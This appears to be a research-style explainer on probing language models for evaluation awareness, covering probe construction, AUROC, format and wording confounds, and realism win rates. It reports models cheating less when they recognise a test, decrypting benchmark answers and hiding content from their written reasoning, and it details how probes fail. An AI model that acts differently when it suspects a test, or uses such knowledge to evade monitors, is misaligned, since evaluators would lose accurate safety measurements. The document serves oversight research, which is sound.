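# Graded or categorical internal states when monitoring evaluation awareness in language models

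## What evaluation awareness is, and what "graded" and "categorical" can mean

Evaluation awareness is a language model's recognition, stated or not, that it is being tested rather than actually used. Developers and outside auditors test models before release to learn how they will behave afterwards, such as whether they will cheat on a task or misuse a password they come across. The results are useful only to the extent that the model behaves in the test as it would in use. A model that can tell the two situations apart may behave differently in each, so auditors want to know when a model has recognized a test. One way to find out is to use a probe, a small classifier that turns the model's internal activity into a number. Whoever builds such a monitor has to decide whether it should report a yes-or-no alarm or a graded estimate.

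In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, a small experiment from November 2026, peralice (2026) put Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5.2 in a honeypot, a task that offers a tempting but illegitimate shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When peralice added a line at the top of the prompt saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. An auditor who ran only the labelled version would therefore have measured about a fifth of the cheating rate found without the label. The same line hardly changed the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, which went from 57% to 53%. peralice calls the work very tentative, since it took a couple of days and used a single honeypot.

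Few real tests are that explicit, but a model can still infer that it is being tested from cues such as an oddly empty file system or a password left in plain view. Awareness can also distort results without making a model look better behaved than it is. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6's BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs of a web-search benchmark in which the model recognised the benchmark and decrypted its answers, which spoils the measurement of search ability. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models on safety evaluations and on comparable decisions in production, and found that all six succeeded less often in the evaluations. An auditor therefore cannot correct for the problem with a fixed adjustment to scores. *Evaluation Awareness as a Threat to External Validity in AI Evaluations*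 describes the consequence for governance, which is that conclusions resting on such tests lose their validity without mitigation.

How common evaluation awareness is depends heavily on what one counts. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tests leading models before their release. According to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the institute's findings, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was under evaluation in 96% of the runs of one such test. cheema's *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (2026) gives Anthropic's own figure for the same model as 43%. The two numbers come from different tests and measure different things. The 96% would include any runs in which the model raised the possibility of a test and then dismissed it. For the 43%, an investigator with tools for reading the model's internals reviewed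 each transcript of an automated audit, and a judge scored the transcript from 1 to 10. The figure counts only scores of 6 or more, which required evidence that awareness had shaped a concrete choice. It leaves out transcripts in which the model was plainly aware of the test but did nothing about it, because those could score no higher than 5.

Definitions differ in the same way. *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026), from Apollo Research, which evaluates models for deception, defines evaluation awareness as both the capability to distinguish testing from deployment and "adapting response behavior accordingly". Defining it as recognition alone is more useful for building a monitor, because that leaves open whether recognition changes the model's behaviour.

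A model may recognise that it is being evaluated without saying so. Verbalised awareness is evaluation awareness that the model states in its reasoning or output. In the AISI tests, for example, Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluators were reading its chain of thought. A monitor that searched the text for such remarks would be simple, but it would miss every case in which the model makes none. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) gives some reason to expect more of these cases, since it finds that several of the properties that make models possible to monitor are weakening. 凤凰网科技 reports that recent models are better than earlier ones at leaving specified content out of their written reasoning when told to, though the institute has no figures for how often this happens in ordinary use. Researchers are therefore interested in reading the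 model's internals directly.

### From activations to a probe score

A language model takes in text as tokens, each a word or a piece of one. For every token the network keeps a list of numbers, several thousand long in a large model, and revises that list in a series of steps, the layers. The numbers that the network computes for a particular input are its activations. (Its weights, by contrast, come from training and stay the same for every input.) Each layer reads the lists, works out a change and adds it to what was already there:

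hₗ₊₁ = hₗ + uₗ

Here hₗ is a token's list as it enters layer l, and uₗ is what that layer adds to it. Part of uₗ depends on the lists of earlier tokens, which is how a cue at the start of a prompt can affect the computation at the end. The running total h is the residual stream. Because layers add to it, whatever an early layer adds stays available to later ones unless one of them cancels it, which is why probes are usually attached there.

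A linear probe multiplies each number in the list by a weight of its own and sums the results. If x₁ to x_d are the d numbers in the residual stream at a chosen layer and token, then

s = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

The result s is the probe score. A researcher collects activations from inputs that are tests and inputs that are not, then fits the weights w and the constant b so that tests tend to score high and other inputs low. Most of the difficulty is in choosing these inputs well. Fitting the probe does not change the language model. The weights define one direction in a space of d dimensions, and the score measures how far along that direction the activations lie. The units of s are arbitrary, so a score of 2 from one probe may not be equivalent to a score of 2 from another.

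The AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the usual measure of how well the scores separate the two kinds of input. It is the chance that a randomly chosen positive case, here a test, scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, here an ordinary request. If three tests score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and three ordinary requests score 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5, the test scores higher in eight of the nine possible pairs (all except 0.2 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 8/9, or about 0.89. Guessing would give 0.5, and perfect separation would give 1.

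AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. A probe that gives every test a score of 1 and every ordinary request a score of 0 has an AUROC of 1, and so does a probe whose scores spread evenly from 1 to 2 for tests and from 0 to 0.9 for ordinary requests. A high AUROC therefore shows that the probe separates tests from other inputs, but it is no evidence about whether the underlying quantity comes in degrees.

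Many probes pass the score through one more step, the logistic function, which squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−s))

A score of 0 becomes 0.5, a score of 2 becomes 0.88 and a score of −2 becomes 0.12. The output looks like a probability, but it should be treated as one only after someone has checked it against observed frequencies. The conversion also pushes high and low scores close to 1 and 0. Seven evenly spaced scores, from −6 to 6 in steps of 2, become roughly 0.002, 0.02, 0.12, 0.5, 0.88, 0.98 and 0.998. Four of the seven are within 0.02 of an end, and a histogram of many such values would have a tall peak at each end and little in between. Anyone testing whether a state is graded should therefore look at s before the conversion, since p can appear to form two groups when the scores do not.

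### Three questions that "graded or categorical" runs together

One question is whether the model's internal state is graded or categorical. Suppose an experimenter collects scores from many inputs at a fixed cue strength, which is the amount of evidence of a test that the experimenter puts into the input. The state is graded if the scores vary along one continuum, and two-state, or "categorical" in the statistical sense, if they are a mixture of a low group and a high group.

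The distinction can also apply to behaviour. As the cue strength or the probe score rises, the rate of cheating (or of whatever the auditor cares about) may fall gradually, drop sharply over a narrow range (a behavioural switch), or barely change. Hsu and Arnesen found that telling agents only that they were under evaluation did not significantly change their performance, but telling them what the evaluation was for changed it substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated objective was correct. A probe for "this is a test" could work perfectly on such agents and still predict little of what they do.

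The person who builds the monitor decides whether it outputs a number or an alarm, but the other two questions can only be answered by measurement.

These are easy to mix up in practice. On the 1-to-10 scale behind the 43% figure, as cheema quotes it, a score from 2 to 5 means that the evidence for the state is weak, or that the state is present but unconnected to anything the model does. A score of 6 or above requires a link to behaviour. Anthropic reports only the share of transcripts scoring 6 or above, so the percentage depends on the state, its effect on behaviour and the cutoff. If the percentage rises, a reader cannot tell whether the state or its effect has changed.

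An invented example shows how much the answers can differ. Two models, A and B, each get a hundred runs at each of five cue strengths. Both take the shortcut if their internal state is below 0.6 and otherwise do the task honestly. For simplicity, we assume the probe reads the state without error.

| Cue strength | Mean score, A and B | Single runs of A | Single runs of B | Shortcut rate, A | Shortcut rate, B |
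|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.00 | −0.05 to 0.05 | all at 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.20 to 0.30 | 75 at 0, 25 at 1 | 100% | 75% |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.45 to 0.55 | 50 at 0, 50 at 1 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.75 | 0.70 to 0.80 | 25 at 0, 75 at 1 | 0% | 25% |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.95 to 1.05 | all at 1 | 0% | 0% |

Model A has a graded state, but its behaviour switches completely between cue strengths 2 and 3. Model B has only two states, but its shortcut rate falls in even steps because more of its runs land in the high state as the cues get stronger. A researcher who plotted mean scores would get the same straight line for both. One who plotted only behaviour would probably mistake A for two-state and B for graded. The columns of single runs show the difference between the models, and averaging removes that information. Averaging over the tokens of one long transcript can mislead in the same way.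 A state that switches on halfway through gives a mean of about 0.5, which looks like mild suspicion throughout.

The Fable 5.2 result has this ambiguity. The cheating rate could have fallen from 34% to 7% because the added line made every run somewhat less inclined to cheat, or because it tipped most runs into a distinct state of treating the task as a test and left the rest unchanged. The data from peralice give only one rate for each of two conditions, so they cannot distinguish these explanations, and were not meant to.

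Knowing whether the state is graded or categorical would not settle whether to report it as a score or a yes-or-no answer either. Smoke can have any density, but a smoke alarm either sounds or stays silent, which suits people who must decide whether to leave. Pregnancy is a yes-or-no condition, but a doctor with an ambiguous test result does better to give a probability than to answer yes or no. Real probes are noisy, so a middling score can arise even with a model like B. It would then reflect the monitor's uncertainty about which state the model is in, and that uncertainty may be worth reporting.

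### The case for an alarm and the case for an estimate

The argument for an alarm is largely procedural. An alarm is simple to act on, and an outsider can audit it by counting how often it went off and how often it was right. Its builder can also set the threshold before seeing any results. This matters when the same company builds the model, runs the safety test and decides whether awareness has invalidated the result. If the company has only a score and no threshold set in advance, it can decide afterwards that 0.7 was acceptable.

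An alarm, however, discards information. With a cut at 0.6, it separates 0.59 from 0.61 but treats 0.61 and 0.99 as the same. In the invented example, a run of model A at 0.55 would change its behaviour if the cue were slightly stronger, while a run at 0.05 would need a much stronger cue, yet neither sets off the alarm. A graded estimate also lets users choose their own cut, which is useful because they differ in which mistakes they can tolerate. An auditor deciding whether to throw out a suspicious transcript may want a low cut, since rerunning a test takes little effort, while someone who must halt an expensive evaluation at every alarm will want a higher one.

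Anyone can compute the alarm from a stored score and a stated threshold, but nobody can recover the score from the alarm. This is a good reason to keep the score in the records, whatever the monitor displays. It is a weaker reason to show the score to the person who has to act, because that person could then choose the threshold after seeing the score.

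## Building a probe and checking what its score measures

The meaning of a probe score depends largely on the prompts used to build the probe. Most probes for evaluation awareness are difference-of-means probes. To build one, researchers run the language model on inputs that suggest a test and on inputs that suggest ordinary use, average the activations for each set, and subtract one average from the other to get a direction in activation space. Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*, applied this method to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, an open-weight model with 80 layers. Several later groups reused their procedure and prompts.

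### The recipe step by step

The inputs come in contrastive pairs, which should differ only in the property of interest. The simplest set that Nguyen and colleagues used has 203 questions about the model's own situation, such as whether it is aware of being evaluated, with "yes" and "no" as lettered options. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter for "yes" and once by the letter for "no". The researchers balanced the letters across the two answers because otherwise the direction might only distinguish A from B.

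Write aₗ(xᵢ⁺) and aₗ(xᵢ⁻) for the activations at layer l, on the answer letter, in the "test" and "not a test" members of pair i. With n pairs, the builder averages the differences and divides the result by its own length:

vₗ = (1/n) Σᵢ [aₗ(xᵢ⁺) − aₗ(xᵢ⁻)]

v̂ₗ = vₗ / ‖vₗ‖

Here ‖vₗ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries of vₗ. Dividing by it leaves a direction of length 1, so a probe does not produce larger scores merely because its two averages lay further apart. To score a new prompt x with T tokens, the builder applies the direction to each token's activations and averages the results:

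sₗ(x) = (1/T) Σₜ hₗ,ₜ(x) · v̂ₗ

This is the linear probe of the previous section, with the entries of v̂ₗ as its weights and b = 0. Suppose each token's activations were only two numbers, averaging (4, 5) on the "test" side and (1, 1) on the other. The difference is (3, 4), and dividing it by its length, 5, gives the direction (0.6, 0.8). A token with activations (2, 1) then scores 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2.

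The subtraction captures every average difference between the two sets, including those the builder didn't intend. Fitting a classifier has the same problem, because the classifier will use whichever difference separates the sets most easily.

The sign of the score also needs checking. The direction comes from single answer letters, but the score averages over a whole prompt. Manek (2026), in *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models*, warns that a higher score therefore need not mean "more like a test". In the results of Nguyen and colleagues, the test-like prompts score below the cutoff. Other groups choose the sign deliberately. For example, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, define higher scores as more deployment-like. Anyone who plans to display the score as a degree of suspicion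 should first confirm on labelled prompts whether higher or lower scores indicate a test.

The recipe yields one probe per layer, so the builder has to choose among them. Nguyen and colleagues had six training sets and therefore 480 probes. For each set, they kept the probe with the highest AUROC on 400 prompts from the Situational Awareness Dataset (SAD), a public benchmark that labels them as testing or deployment. The six selected probes had AUROCs from 0.642 to 0.829, and the best four were at layers 23 and 24. The researchers carried forward the layer-23 probe built from the yes-or-no questions, which had an AUROC of 0.816, because it generalised best to other datasets. A random direction at the same layer reached 0.517, a classifier using only prompt length 0.584, and one counting special characters 0.598.

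These controls rule out some trivial explanations, but the comparison with the random direction slightly favors the real probe. The real probe came from the best of 80 layers, chosen on the same 400 prompts used to compute its AUROC, while the random direction was tested at one fixed layer. A cleaner design would choose the layer on one set of prompts and report the AUROC on another, or use the best layer for the random direction too.

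To turn scores into verdicts, Nguyen and colleagues needed a cut. They took the one that maximises Youden's J on SAD:

J = sensitivity + specificity − 1 = hit rate − false alarm rate

Sensitivity is another name for the hit rate, and specificity is the share of ordinary requests that the probe does not flag. J is 0 for a cut that flags both kinds of prompt equally often and 1 for a cut that makes no mistakes. In the earlier example, three tests score 2.0, 1.0 and 0.2, and three ordinary requests score 0.5, −0.5 and −1.5. A cut at 0.7 catches two of the three tests with no false alarms. A cut at 0 catches all three tests but also flags one of the three ordinary requests. Both cuts have a J of 2/3 because J weights the two error rates equally. J also doesn't account for how rare tests are among the inputs, so using it to choose a cut is a convenient default, not a considered way to set an alarm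 threshold. An AUROC of 0.816 is compatible with many pairs of hit and false alarm rates, and the paper's text doesn't report the cut or the pair of rates it produced on SAD.

With the classification threshold fixed, the researchers ran the probe on four sets of prompts meant to catch deception. It classified all of the prompts in the insider trading set as test-like, along with 94% of those in the deliberate underperformance set, 81% in the role-playing set and 37% in the lying set. They took this as a sign that the model represents many safety tests as artificial. The probe also misclassified as tests some prompts from the ordinary-use datasets that resembled maths benchmark questions, such as a request to find the three least common values in a list.

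### Comparing models and layers

Chaudhary, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models*, applied the same method to 15 models with 0.27 to 70 billion parameters to test whether larger models are more evaluation-aware. They used the same 203 questions and the same SAD prompts, and summarised each model by how far its best layer's AUROC was from 0.5. By this measure, a layer where the probe ranks the prompts backwards counts as much as one where it ranks them correctly. They too chose a threshold by Youden's J, but this doesn't affect their main result because AUROC doesn't use a threshold.

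They report a power law, in which each tenfold increase in parameters multiplies the distance from 0.5 by the same factor, and propose using it for forecasting. The distance cannot exceed 0.5, so the law could hold only over a limited range. The measurement also seems delicate. The researchers left the Qwen family out of the main analysis because its scores did not rise with size. They connected this lack of increase with reports that the models had seen benchmark data in training. For one other model, the peak score depended substantially on the chat template, the markup that separates the user's turn from the model's.

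Manek repeated the exercise on 11 models, including Qwen and more sizes within a family. Depth in the table runs from 0 at the start of the network to 1 at the end. The last column shows each model's accuracy when Manek asked it directly whether a SAD prompt came from evaluation or deployment. Guessing would give 0.5.

| Model and parameters | Best AUROC | Depth of best layer | Accuracy when asked |
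|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5, 0.5 billion | 0.711 | 0.330 | 0.560 |
| Qwen 2.5, 1.5 billion | 0.791 | 0.960 | 0.492 |
| Qwen 2.5, 3 billion | 0.792 | 0.970 | 0.475 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7 billion | 0.690 | 0.560 | 0.590 |
| Qwen 2.5, 14 billion | 0.754 | 0.021 | 0.615 |
| Qwen 2.5, 32 billion | 0.730 | 0.031 | 0.588 |
| Gemma 2, 2 billion | 0.756 | 0.885 | 0.770 |
| Gemma 2, 9 billion | 0.660 | 0.976 | 0.610 |
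| Gemma 2, 27 billion | 0.586 | 0.304 | 0.507 |
| Llama 3.2, 1 billion | 0.873 | 0.375 | 0.508 |
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion | 0.694 | 0.430 | 0.515 |

In Qwen 2.5, the best layer moves from the end of the network at 1.5 and 3 billion parameters to the first few layers at 14 and 32 billion. Gemma 2 also shifts earlier at its largest size, while the two Llama models, which are close in size, both peak in the middle. AUROC rises and falls with size in Qwen and declines throughout in Gemma. Manek concludes that the results do not support a simple universal power law. The two main analyses used models from different generations, so each could be right about its own models, but a forecast for future models needs a pattern that holds across families. Both groups tested Qwen 2.5, and neither found a steady rise with size.

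A builder should therefore choose the layer separately for each model. Even within one model, the best layer can be hard to identify. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) reanalysed Manek's released data and found that resampling the SAD prompts moved the best layer across 26% of the network for the median model and 83% for the least stable model. The AUROC curve is nearly flat around its peak, so small changes in the data determine which layer scores highest. The best depth may still shift with model scale, but a single best layer per model is too unstable to show it.

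The early peaks may also mean that the probe is responding mainly to vocabulary. In the first few layers, a token's activations contain little information from the tokens around it, so averaging them over a prompt gives something close to a count of the words it contains. Manek's tentative explanation is that larger models may encode the evaluation context more abstractly and have it available sooner.

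### What the score may track instead

Benchmarks usually have a recognisable layout, such as a question with four lettered options, and real requests usually do not. A probe can therefore separate the two by format alone. In *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?*, Devbunova (2026) tested this on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct by varying context and format independently. The four groups of prompts were benchmark questions, real user requests, similar user requests rewritten as benchmark items, and opening lines from a dialogue benchmark, which are tests in conversational form. Devbunova trained the standard probe, a linear classifier, only on benchmark questions and ordinary requests, matched for length. She trained a second probe on all four groups, so that format no longer indicated whether a prompt was an evaluation. The table shows the share of prompts that each probe classified as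 evaluation.

| Prompts | Standard probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark questions | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests in conversational form | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests as written | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests rewritten as benchmark items | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The standard probe had learned to detect layout, and genre made almost no difference. When Devbunova rewrote user requests in a formal academic tone but kept them free-form, the probe classified about 0% of them as evaluation. The control is to rewrite real requests in the format of benchmark items and count how many the probe flags.

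It is less clear that the second probe detected evaluation context. All of its conversational tests came from one dataset, they were shorter than the other prompts, and the first line of a dialogue gives little sign of a test. The probe may have learned to recognise that dataset instead. Devbunova describes these prompts as a proxy. A stricter check would keep whole datasets out of training and see whether the probe still works on conversational tests from a source that was not in the training data.

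Rewriting prompts without changing their format is a weaker control. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (Nayan, Sampath Kumar and colleagues, 2026) trained a probe on SAD prompts and tested it on rewritten versions of others. The probe's AUROC stayed at 0.98 or above, even though the rewrites cut one model's own accuracy at telling the two kinds of prompt apart from 0.575 to 0.338. The paper concludes that the internal distinction survives when the model's answers fail. That may be so, but the two halves of SAD differ in much more than phrasing, and a paraphrase could leave many of those differences in place. Noël found that a classifier given only word counts separates the two halves with an AUROC of 0.993. Because the classifier learned from SAD's own labels, which a difference-of-means probe does not use, its score does not show that word counts beat probes, but it does make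 a high AUROC on SAD weak evidence of anything deeper than wording.

Noël's main experiment varied the prompts that define the direction. Noël wrote six ways of telling a model that it is being evaluated and six ways of telling it that it is in ordinary use, and combined them into 36 pairs, or wrappers, around identical task text. Each wrapper gives its own probe. Across four sizes of Qwen 2.5, the correlation between probe performance and model size ranged from −0.99 to +0.94 depending on the wrapper, and was positive for 21 wrappers and negative for 15. One description of a supervised trial gave +0.94 when paired with text describing an agent midway through a job, and −0.82 when paired with text describing a private everyday chat. A researcher who used only one wrapper could have reported either trend in good faith, which may partly explain why the published trends disagree.

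Four models are very few for a correlation, so Noël checked whether the trends were noise. He split the scoring prompts into halves, and the trend for each wrapper was largely the same in both (a correlation of 0.874 after correcting for the smaller samples). Two other families, Qwen3 and OLMo-2, also had positive trends with some wrappers and negative trends with others. So the wrapper makes a repeatable difference for these models, though the exact size of the effect is uncertain.

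The remedy follows from how the errors average out. If a study uses k wrappers and n blocks of scoring prompts, the reliability of its comparison between models is

R = V_m / (V_m + V_mw/k + V_mi/n + V_r/(kn))

V_m is the variance due to real differences between models. V_mw is the variance that arises because wrappers affect some models differently from others, V_mi is the same for scoring prompts, and V_r is the remainder. Adding scoring prompts shrinks only the terms divided by n. In Noël's data V_mw was 13.4 times V_mi, so a design with one wrapper had a reliability of 0.018, and unlimited scoring prompts would raise it only to 0.021. Unlimited wrappers would raise it to 0.541, still below the conventional standard of 0.80. If models really differ as much as the published scores suggest, however, about nine wrappers would meet that standard.

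The wrapper matters even when a monitor covers a single model and does not have to rank models. Noël compared directions by their cosine, which is 1 when they coincide and 0 when they are perpendicular. Two directions built from the same wrapper with different task texts had a cosine of 0.9995, while two built from different wrappers averaged 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees. A transcript could therefore score high on one probe and low on another, though both are meant to measure the same thing. Anyone who wants to report a graded estimate should build several probes from different wordings and compare their scores on the same transcripts, because a middling score on one probe may reflect its wording more than mild suspicion in the model.

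Noël also tested how well meaningless directions score, using a coin flip to decide which member of each contrastive pair counts as the "test" and keeping the rest of the method the same, including the choice of the best layer. Across four Qwen models and two prompt formats, the AUROCs of these directions were 70% to 116% as far from 0.5 as those Manek had reported for the real ones. For the 7-billion-parameter model, they did better than the real probe under both formats. The relevant baseline is therefore an AUROC well above 0.5, though the real directions may still carry information. The scaling result of Chaudhary and colleagues held up better, as the correlation with size fell only from 0.60 to 0.56 after Noël corrected for the advantage of picking the best layer. Applying the more demanding coin-flip control to that result would require running all 15 models again.

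### There is no label for recognition

Passing all of these controls would show only that a probe can separate tests from ordinary requests. Evaluation awareness means that the model recognised a test, and no dataset records that for individual runs. Builders therefore have to train or check the probe against a substitute, and that substitute limits what a high score can mean.

The usual label is context, meaning whether the prompt came from a test. This label is objective and easy to obtain, and it supports the claim that a prompt resembles known tests in the model's activations. That helps find unrealistic tests, but it doesn't show that the model recognised a test. A model may treat a benchmark item as an ordinary request, and real users sometimes test a model for their own reasons, as *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues,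 2026) points out. The finding that every insider-trading prompt looked test-like is likewise only about resemblance to known tests.

One could instead ask the model whether it is being tested. Its answer shows whether it can tell a test from ordinary use when asked, but the question changes the input, and the model may not have considered the matter before. The answers also need the same controls as the probes. Nayan and colleagues tested a range of open models on Devbunova's four groups of prompts, and the best reached an AUROC of only 0.622. Some that had done well on ordinary transcripts fell to chance, apparently because they had relied on format. Self-report and probes can also diverge widely. In Manek's results, the smallest Llama model had the best probe of all 11 models but answered at chance. However, only 60% of its answers were usable.

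Labels based on verbalised awareness avoid the leading question, because they come from what the model writes unprompted. In *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models*, Abdelnabi and Salem (2025) had another language model mark passages of reasoning that mentioned a possible test, then trained probes to distinguish activations on those passages from activations on ordinary reasoning. Accuracy on unseen prompts was between 92.7% and 95.4% for three models. But these probes read the activations while the model was writing about being tested, so they may largely detect the topic of the text, which a monitor could get by reading the text. For one of the models, they also probed the last token before it began to write, and accuracy fell from about 95% to 71%. Probes trained this way can support a claim about reasoning that mentions tests, but it remains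 unclear whether they also detect when a model recognises a test without saying so.

The choice between these labels can change which model appears more aware of being evaluated. When AISI asked models after an interaction whether it had been an evaluation, Claude Opus 4.6 identified 45.5% of evaluations, against 12.5% for Opus 4.5. Yet Opus 4.6 mentioned being evaluated without being asked less often than Opus 4.5 did, at 2.3% against 11.0%, according to Anthropic figures cited by Donnelly and colleagues. Nayan and colleagues correlated six measures of evaluation awareness across about 35 models and found a significant relationship in only one of the 15 pairs. With so few models, they could have missed modest correlations, but their result gives no reason to treat the measures as interchangeable.

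A probe trained on behavioural labels can be used to predict when a model will drop a shortcut or refuse a request, which is what auditors ultimately care about. It cannot show that recognising the evaluation caused the behaviour, since a model may refuse a request because the request is harmful. Using behaviour as the label also means that a relationship between the score and behaviour is no longer independent evidence that awareness affects what the model does.

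The remaining option is to build a model for which we know, or nearly know, the answer. Donnelly and colleagues trained a model to add a particular symbol to its reply whenever it thinks it is being evaluated, and the best of ten probes predicted the symbol with a median AUROC of only 0.661. The symbol mostly follows the cues of exam-style questions and is itself a trained behaviour, so a successful probe would support a claim only about this model and this kind of cue. Failure is more informative because the cues are conspicuous, and if a probe misses them here, there is little reason to expect it to detect subtler recognition elsewhere.

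## Varying the strength of test cues and fitting a response curve

Comparing tests with ordinary requests gives a probe's response at only two points, and a straight line, a gentle bend and a sudden jump can all pass through two points. To see how the response grows, an experimenter needs prompts in between, ordered by how much evidence of a test they contain. Plotting the response against this cue strength gives a response curve. The response can be the probe score, the model's answer when someone asks whether it is in a test, or the rate of a behaviour such as cheating. Those are all easy to define. Cue strength is harder, because evidence of a test has no natural unit. (An experimenter can also push the activations directly, known as steering, which varies an internal dose and leaves the text alone.)

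### Building a scale of cue strength

The simplest scale counts cues. A scenario might get one point for a placeholder file name and another for lettered answer options. This treats all cues as equally strong, which they probably aren't, but a regression can supply weights. In an early study, *Do models know when they are being evaluated?*, Pimpale, Giles and colleagues (2025) collected 198 chat prompts and agent transcripts. They asked several models whether each prompt or transcript was an evaluation, using 162 wordings of the question, and averaged the answers to get each model's stated probability. They scored every prompt for features such as typos and regressed the stated probability on those features using LASSO, a linear regression with a penalty that sets weak coefficients to zero.

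In chat prompts, multiple-choice options were the strongest sign of a test, and typos pointed to real use. In agent transcripts, generic file names made a scenario look less real, while a user who changed the requirements midway made it look more real. A formal system prompt pointed to a test in chat but to real use in agent transcripts. Pimpale and colleagues attribute this difference to how they generated the "real" agent transcripts, using a tool with a formal system prompt. The regression weights may therefore not carry over to other collections of prompts. The researchers also used the same prompts to find the features and fit the regression, which probably makes the fit look better than it is.

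It is safer for the experimenter to set the cues, changing one thing at a time. Gupta, Zhang and Jin (2026) did this in *Many Biases, One Circuit* with a user's hint towards a wrong answer, which they phrased at several strengths. An experimenter could vary test cues in a similar way, from a remark that someone may review the session to a statement that the task is part of a benchmark. The order of the cues by strength would still be a guess and would need checking.

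Another approach is to rewrite an existing test to look more like real use. *Probe-Rewrite-Evaluate* (Xiong, Bhargava and colleagues, 2025) scored 371 role-playing prompts with the layer-23 probe from Nguyen and colleagues, treating higher scores as more deployment-like. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote seven more natural versions of each prompt, and the study kept the highest-scoring one, or the original if none beat it. The mean score rose from 0.056 to 0.073, and the share of prompts above the probe's cutoff rose from 14.8% to 26.4%. Across six models, deceptive answers fell by an average of 25 percentage points, ranging from 39 points for Llama 3.3 70B to under 3 for the smallest model.

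The pipeline gives every prompt a continuous realism score, but there are several reasons not to use that score as a scale of cue strength:

- The probe chose the rewrites, so plotting the same probe's response against this scale would be circular. Keeping the best of seven also raises the score partly by luck. The study's control, which perturbed sentences at random, doesn't correct for that. Seven neutral paraphrases, with the highest-scoring one kept, would.
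- The instructions to the rewriter were to remove lists and other formatting. Devbunova found that probes of this kind respond mostly to format, so the scale may largely measure layout. It also inherits the wording used to build the probe, which Noël showed can change the direction a great deal.
- The rewrites sometimes changed the task. One original prompt has the model play an employee whose manager asks why a deadline was missed. In the rewrite, a user who missed the deadline asks what to tell the manager. A model may well lie in character and still advise a user to be honest, whether or not it suspects a test.
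- Each prompt has only two versions, which is too few to trace a curve.

### Ordering transcripts by forced choice

The remaining approach is to have a judge compare transcripts in pairs. Kissane, MacDiarmid and Roger (2026), in *Measuring and improving coding audit realism with deployment resources*, used it on audits by Petri, a tool in which an auditor model plays the user and simulates the environment for the model under test. They showed a judge model one audit transcript and one real transcript and asked which looked more real. The realism win rate is the share of pairs in which the judge picks the audit. When they gave the auditor real system prompts, tool definitions and codebases, the average win rate over 50 audits rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. The tested model's cheating rate did not change significantly.

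A forced choice is useful because the answer doesn't depend on the judge's criterion. Suppose a judge finds an amount of evidence e that a transcript is a test. If we ask "is this a test?", the judge answers yes when e exceeds some criterion c. A judge with a low c flags more transcripts than one with a high c, even if both separate tests from real use equally well. If we instead ask which of two transcripts is the test, the judge only has to compare e₁ with e₂ and doesn't use c.

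Kissane and colleagues also asked a judge to rate single transcripts from 0 to 10. Its ratings of the audits clustered on a few values. Its ratings of real transcripts formed two groups, and it confidently marked some real sessions as tests. Win rates for the audits varied much more smoothly. Two groups of ratings can therefore result from how a judge uses the scale, so they are weak evidence that the judge has two internal states.

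A model forced to choose between two options can still favour one position. In *Measuring eval awareness: the realism win rate is fragile*, Menon found that judges favoured whichever transcript came second. Moving the test transcript from first to second place raised its win rate by 30 to 43 points with Claude Sonnet 4.5 as judge and by 7 to 9 points with Opus 4.5. Position bias also appears in tasks other than judging realism. In *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models* (2026), Gemma 3 12B chose option A in only 44.6% of 100,000 population comparisons, although the set contained both orders of every pair.

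Showing each pair in both orders reduces the distortion from order bias but doesn't eliminate it. Suppose a judge can always spot the test, but in 40% of pairs it ignores the content and calls the second transcript real. The test then wins (is called real) 40% of the time when shown second and never when shown first, so its balanced win rate is 20% instead of 0%. On this simple model, the order effect that Menon measured for Sonnet 4.5 would produce balanced win rates of 15% to 22%. The observed rates were 28% to 45%, while the same judge's ratings of single transcripts implied 0%. Order bias could therefore explain perhaps half of the gap. Some of the rest may arise because Menon averaged three ratings per transcript, which reduces noise that remains in a single comparison.

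The win rate also depends on which real transcripts the experimenter uses. Kissane and colleagues found that real conversations involving harmful requests tended to lose to more ordinary real ones. An audit about resisting shutdown had a win rate near 0% even with the real resources, and 15.0% after they rewrote only the scenario. Win rates are also low for newer models. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reports baseline win rates of 10% for Sonnet 4.6, 2% for Opus 4.8 and 1% for GPT-5.5, with each model judging its own audits. The refinement method that used the most compute raised these to 26%, 7% and 6%. When nearly every test loses to nearly every real transcript, tests with quite different amounts of evidence all have win rates close to zero.

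Comparing the tests with one another avoids this floor. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard way to turn pairwise results into a scale, gives each transcript i a strength θᵢ such that

P(i looks more like a test than j) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

A difference of 1 means that the judge picks i 73% of the time, and a difference of 2 means 88%. So if A beats B in 73% of comparisons and B beats C in 73%, A should beat C in about 88%. If it doesn't, these transcripts don't lie on a single scale, and a response curve drawn against one would mean little.

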